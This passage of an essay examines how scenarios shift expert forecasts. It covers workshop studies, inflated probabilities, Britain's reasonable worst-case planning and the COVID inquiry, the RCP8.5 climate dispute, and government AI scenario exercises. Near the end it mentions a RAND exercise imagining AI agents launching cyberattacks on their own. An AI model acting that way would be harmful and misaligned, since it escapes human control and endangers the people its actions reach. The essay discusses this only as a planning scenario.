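In the workshop at an ocean port, experts changed 70% of their judgements after seeing every scenario, while their average confidence stayed at 81%. The changes tended to follow how an investment fared in the expert's scenario. Among the judgements that changed, 63% became more favourable when the scenario made the investment useful, and 69% became less favourable when it made the investment wasteful.

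After one scenario in the first workshop, experts changed 36% of the judgements they had held with the highest confidence, compared with 73% of the others. Part of this gap comes from the way change was measured, because someone who is already completely sure can't become surer. But Phadnis and colleagues also suspect that confident experts discount a scenario that doesn't match their own view of the future, and that only a very well-argued one will persuade them.

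The agencies wanted everyone's advice, so there was no control group, and a day of discussion with colleagues might have produced some of the changes without any scenario. The experts were also asked what would be useful if the stories came true, not whether they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's biologists gave their estimates in a similar conditional form.

Reading several scenarios can also push people's estimates further apart. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming either a best or a worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite case gave more extreme forecasts, although it should have made no difference to what would follow from the case they were assuming. A reader who sees a good AI future beside a catastrophic one may likewise judge the catastrophe to be worse than if she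 had seen it alone. The experiments didn't test whether the contrast also makes an outcome seem more likely.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reported another side effect in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had experts on Canada and Japan imagine many ways those countries' futures might go. The more outcomes they imagined in detail, the more probability they gave to each, until the total passed 100%. Someone might, for instance, give three kinds of AI-related disaster a 15% chance each and no disaster 85%, which adds up to 130%. Scaled to 100%, the chance of some disaster is about 35%, not 45%.

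According to CXO Advisory's summary of the book, open-minded experts were better forecasters but also more prone to inflating their probability estimates when they considered scenarios. The specialists most willing to entertain an AI scenario may therefore be the ones whose estimates it distorts most. Tversky and Koehler's support theory also predicts this inflation. An author who wants a sound estimate should ask experts for the probabilities of all the outcomes together, including the dull ones, and check that they add up to 100%.

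Scenarios seem to improve decisions more than they improve probability estimates. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), people used either scenarios or forecasts to choose a policy for managing a fishery. The two groups explored the options in a similar way, but the people with scenarios more often chose policies that did well across the whole range of uncertainty. In Phadnis and colleagues' last workshop, support for the least flexible investment approach fell from 65% to 50%. A virologist could come away from a pandemic scenario wanting better outbreak monitoring without changing her estimate of how likely AI is to cause a pandemic.

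### The reasonable worst case

The British government puts this into practice with a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of the main dangers it plans for, such as floods, terrorist attacks and power cuts. It defines the scenario as the worst plausible form the danger could take, after officials set aside highly unlikely variations. An asteroid destroying London is conceivable, but no council could plan for it, and trying to would take money from more likely emergencies.

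The Cabinet Office runs the process. The department responsible for each danger drafts a scenario, which scientists, intelligence staff and outside experts then challenge. Officials score the scenario's impact and, unlike most corporate planners, estimate the probability that it will happen within a few years. The government keeps the full assessment secret and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register.

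Specialists can still misjudge which worst cases are plausible. Before 2020, Britain's worst-case scenario for an influenza pandemic assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die, about 820,000 people. For other new infectious diseases, the 2017 register gave a figure of up to 100 deaths. COVID was one of these other diseases, and it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. In July 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic criticised the reliance on a single scenario for each danger and recommended assessing a wider range. It also found that officials had planned to cope with the deaths in their worst case and had thought too little about preventing them.

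Specialists wrote and checked the influenza scenario, which made it credible but did not make it the right scenario. An AI pandemic scenario that every virologist accepts could fail in the same way, by describing the outbreak that virologists already expect. The 2023 register listed AI among its chronic, or slow-moving, risks and did not give AI as a whole its own worst case.

### When the worst case became "business as usual"

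Climate scientists have argued in public for years about a worst-case scenario called RCP8.5. It is the highest of four standard greenhouse gas pathways that modellers prepared around 2010 so that research groups could compare their results. It is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it would cause by 2100. The scenario assumed no climate policy and roughly a fivefold rise in coal use, which would lead to almost 5°C of warming by the end of the century. Many researchers, and the journalists who reported their work, called it "business as usual", which presented a scenario at the high end of the range as a forecast.

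In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters used an article in *Nature* to ask their colleagues to stop treating RCP8.5, a scenario with very high coal use, as the likely outcome. They considered that much coal very unlikely and thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming. In their view, treating the extreme as likely makes cutting emissions look harder than it is, which encourages defeatism, and it misleads people who need to know which climate to plan for. They thought RCP8.5 could still show what an unlikely, very hot future would be like.

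Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the pathway later that year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched it to within 1%, and considered the pathway useful for planning to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on high estimates of emissions from land use, which offset lower ones from fossil fuels. Even with fifteen years of data, specialists disagreed about whether emissions were following the pathway.

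In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and ten colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, arguing that researchers had neglected outcomes such as worldwide famine, the collapse of societies and human extinction, partly because scientists prefer to avoid drama. They thought it reckless to face rapid warming without knowing the worst that could happen, and asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, for a special report on catastrophic climate change. They also argued that knowing the worst can lead people to act, as when the prospect of nuclear winter strengthened the case for disarmament in the 1980s.

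Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that climate research already gave too much attention to extreme scenarios, because so much of it relied on RCP8.5. They also described harms that Hausfather and Peters had not listed, warning that stories of doom can make young people anxious and depressed and can lend support to rash or despotic policies. Their example was the overpopulation scare of the 1960s and 1970s, which they linked to forced sterilisation and forced abortion in several countries. Kemp and his colleagues answered that catastrophic risks are neglected, plausible and safe to study.

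The two sides disagreed partly because Burgess and his colleagues were discussing the emissions that researchers assume, while Kemp's group was discussing warming and its effects on people. Even moderate emissions could make the world very hot if the climate is more sensitive than expected. Showing that nobody will burn that much coal rules out one route to extreme warming, but Kemp's case doesn't depend on that route.

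The mislabelling did have political consequences. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "gold standard science" that gave federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading research and cited scientists' own warnings against presenting the pathway as likely. The basic case for man-made warming doesn't depend on RCP8.5, just as the AI risk argument doesn't depend on one pandemic story. But calling a worst case the expected one let opponents quote specialists against other specialists. Nobody seems to have measured how much trust climate scientists lost as a result, if any.

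### Governments write their own AI stories

Some governments and research organisations have applied these methods to AI. For the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, developed with experts from inside and outside government. They range from powerful AI that behaves unpredictably to AI that disappoints everybody. In early 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treated all four as plausible. Both sets fit Wack's advice, whether by design or not, because a specialist who thinks AI is overrated can find her own view among them.

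These stories focus more on how AI might develop than on how it might kill people, so they contain few of the details that virologists or grid engineers tend to dispute. The OECD's scenarios are closer to lists of conditions than to thrillers. That probably makes them easier for specialists to accept but less memorable.

RAND has tried a more dramatic form of scenario planning in its "Day After" exercises on advanced AI, some of which it wrote up in 2025. Participants play the American president's senior advisers and respond to a crisis. In one exercise, they must work out whether a foreign state, a criminal group or AI agents acting on their own are behind a wave of cyberattacks. Players can decide what they would do without believing that the attack will happen. *AI 2027* drew on similar role-playing, but it presents one story as a best guess.

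None of these projects seems to have published evidence on whether specialists found the stories credible, or whether taking part changed their views on AI. Collecting it would take little effort. The transport experts filled in the same short questionnaire before their workshop and twice during it, and a government could ask the virologists and engineers it invites to an AI exercise to do the same. It could also have half of them hold a discussion without a scenario, which the transport agencies didn't allow.
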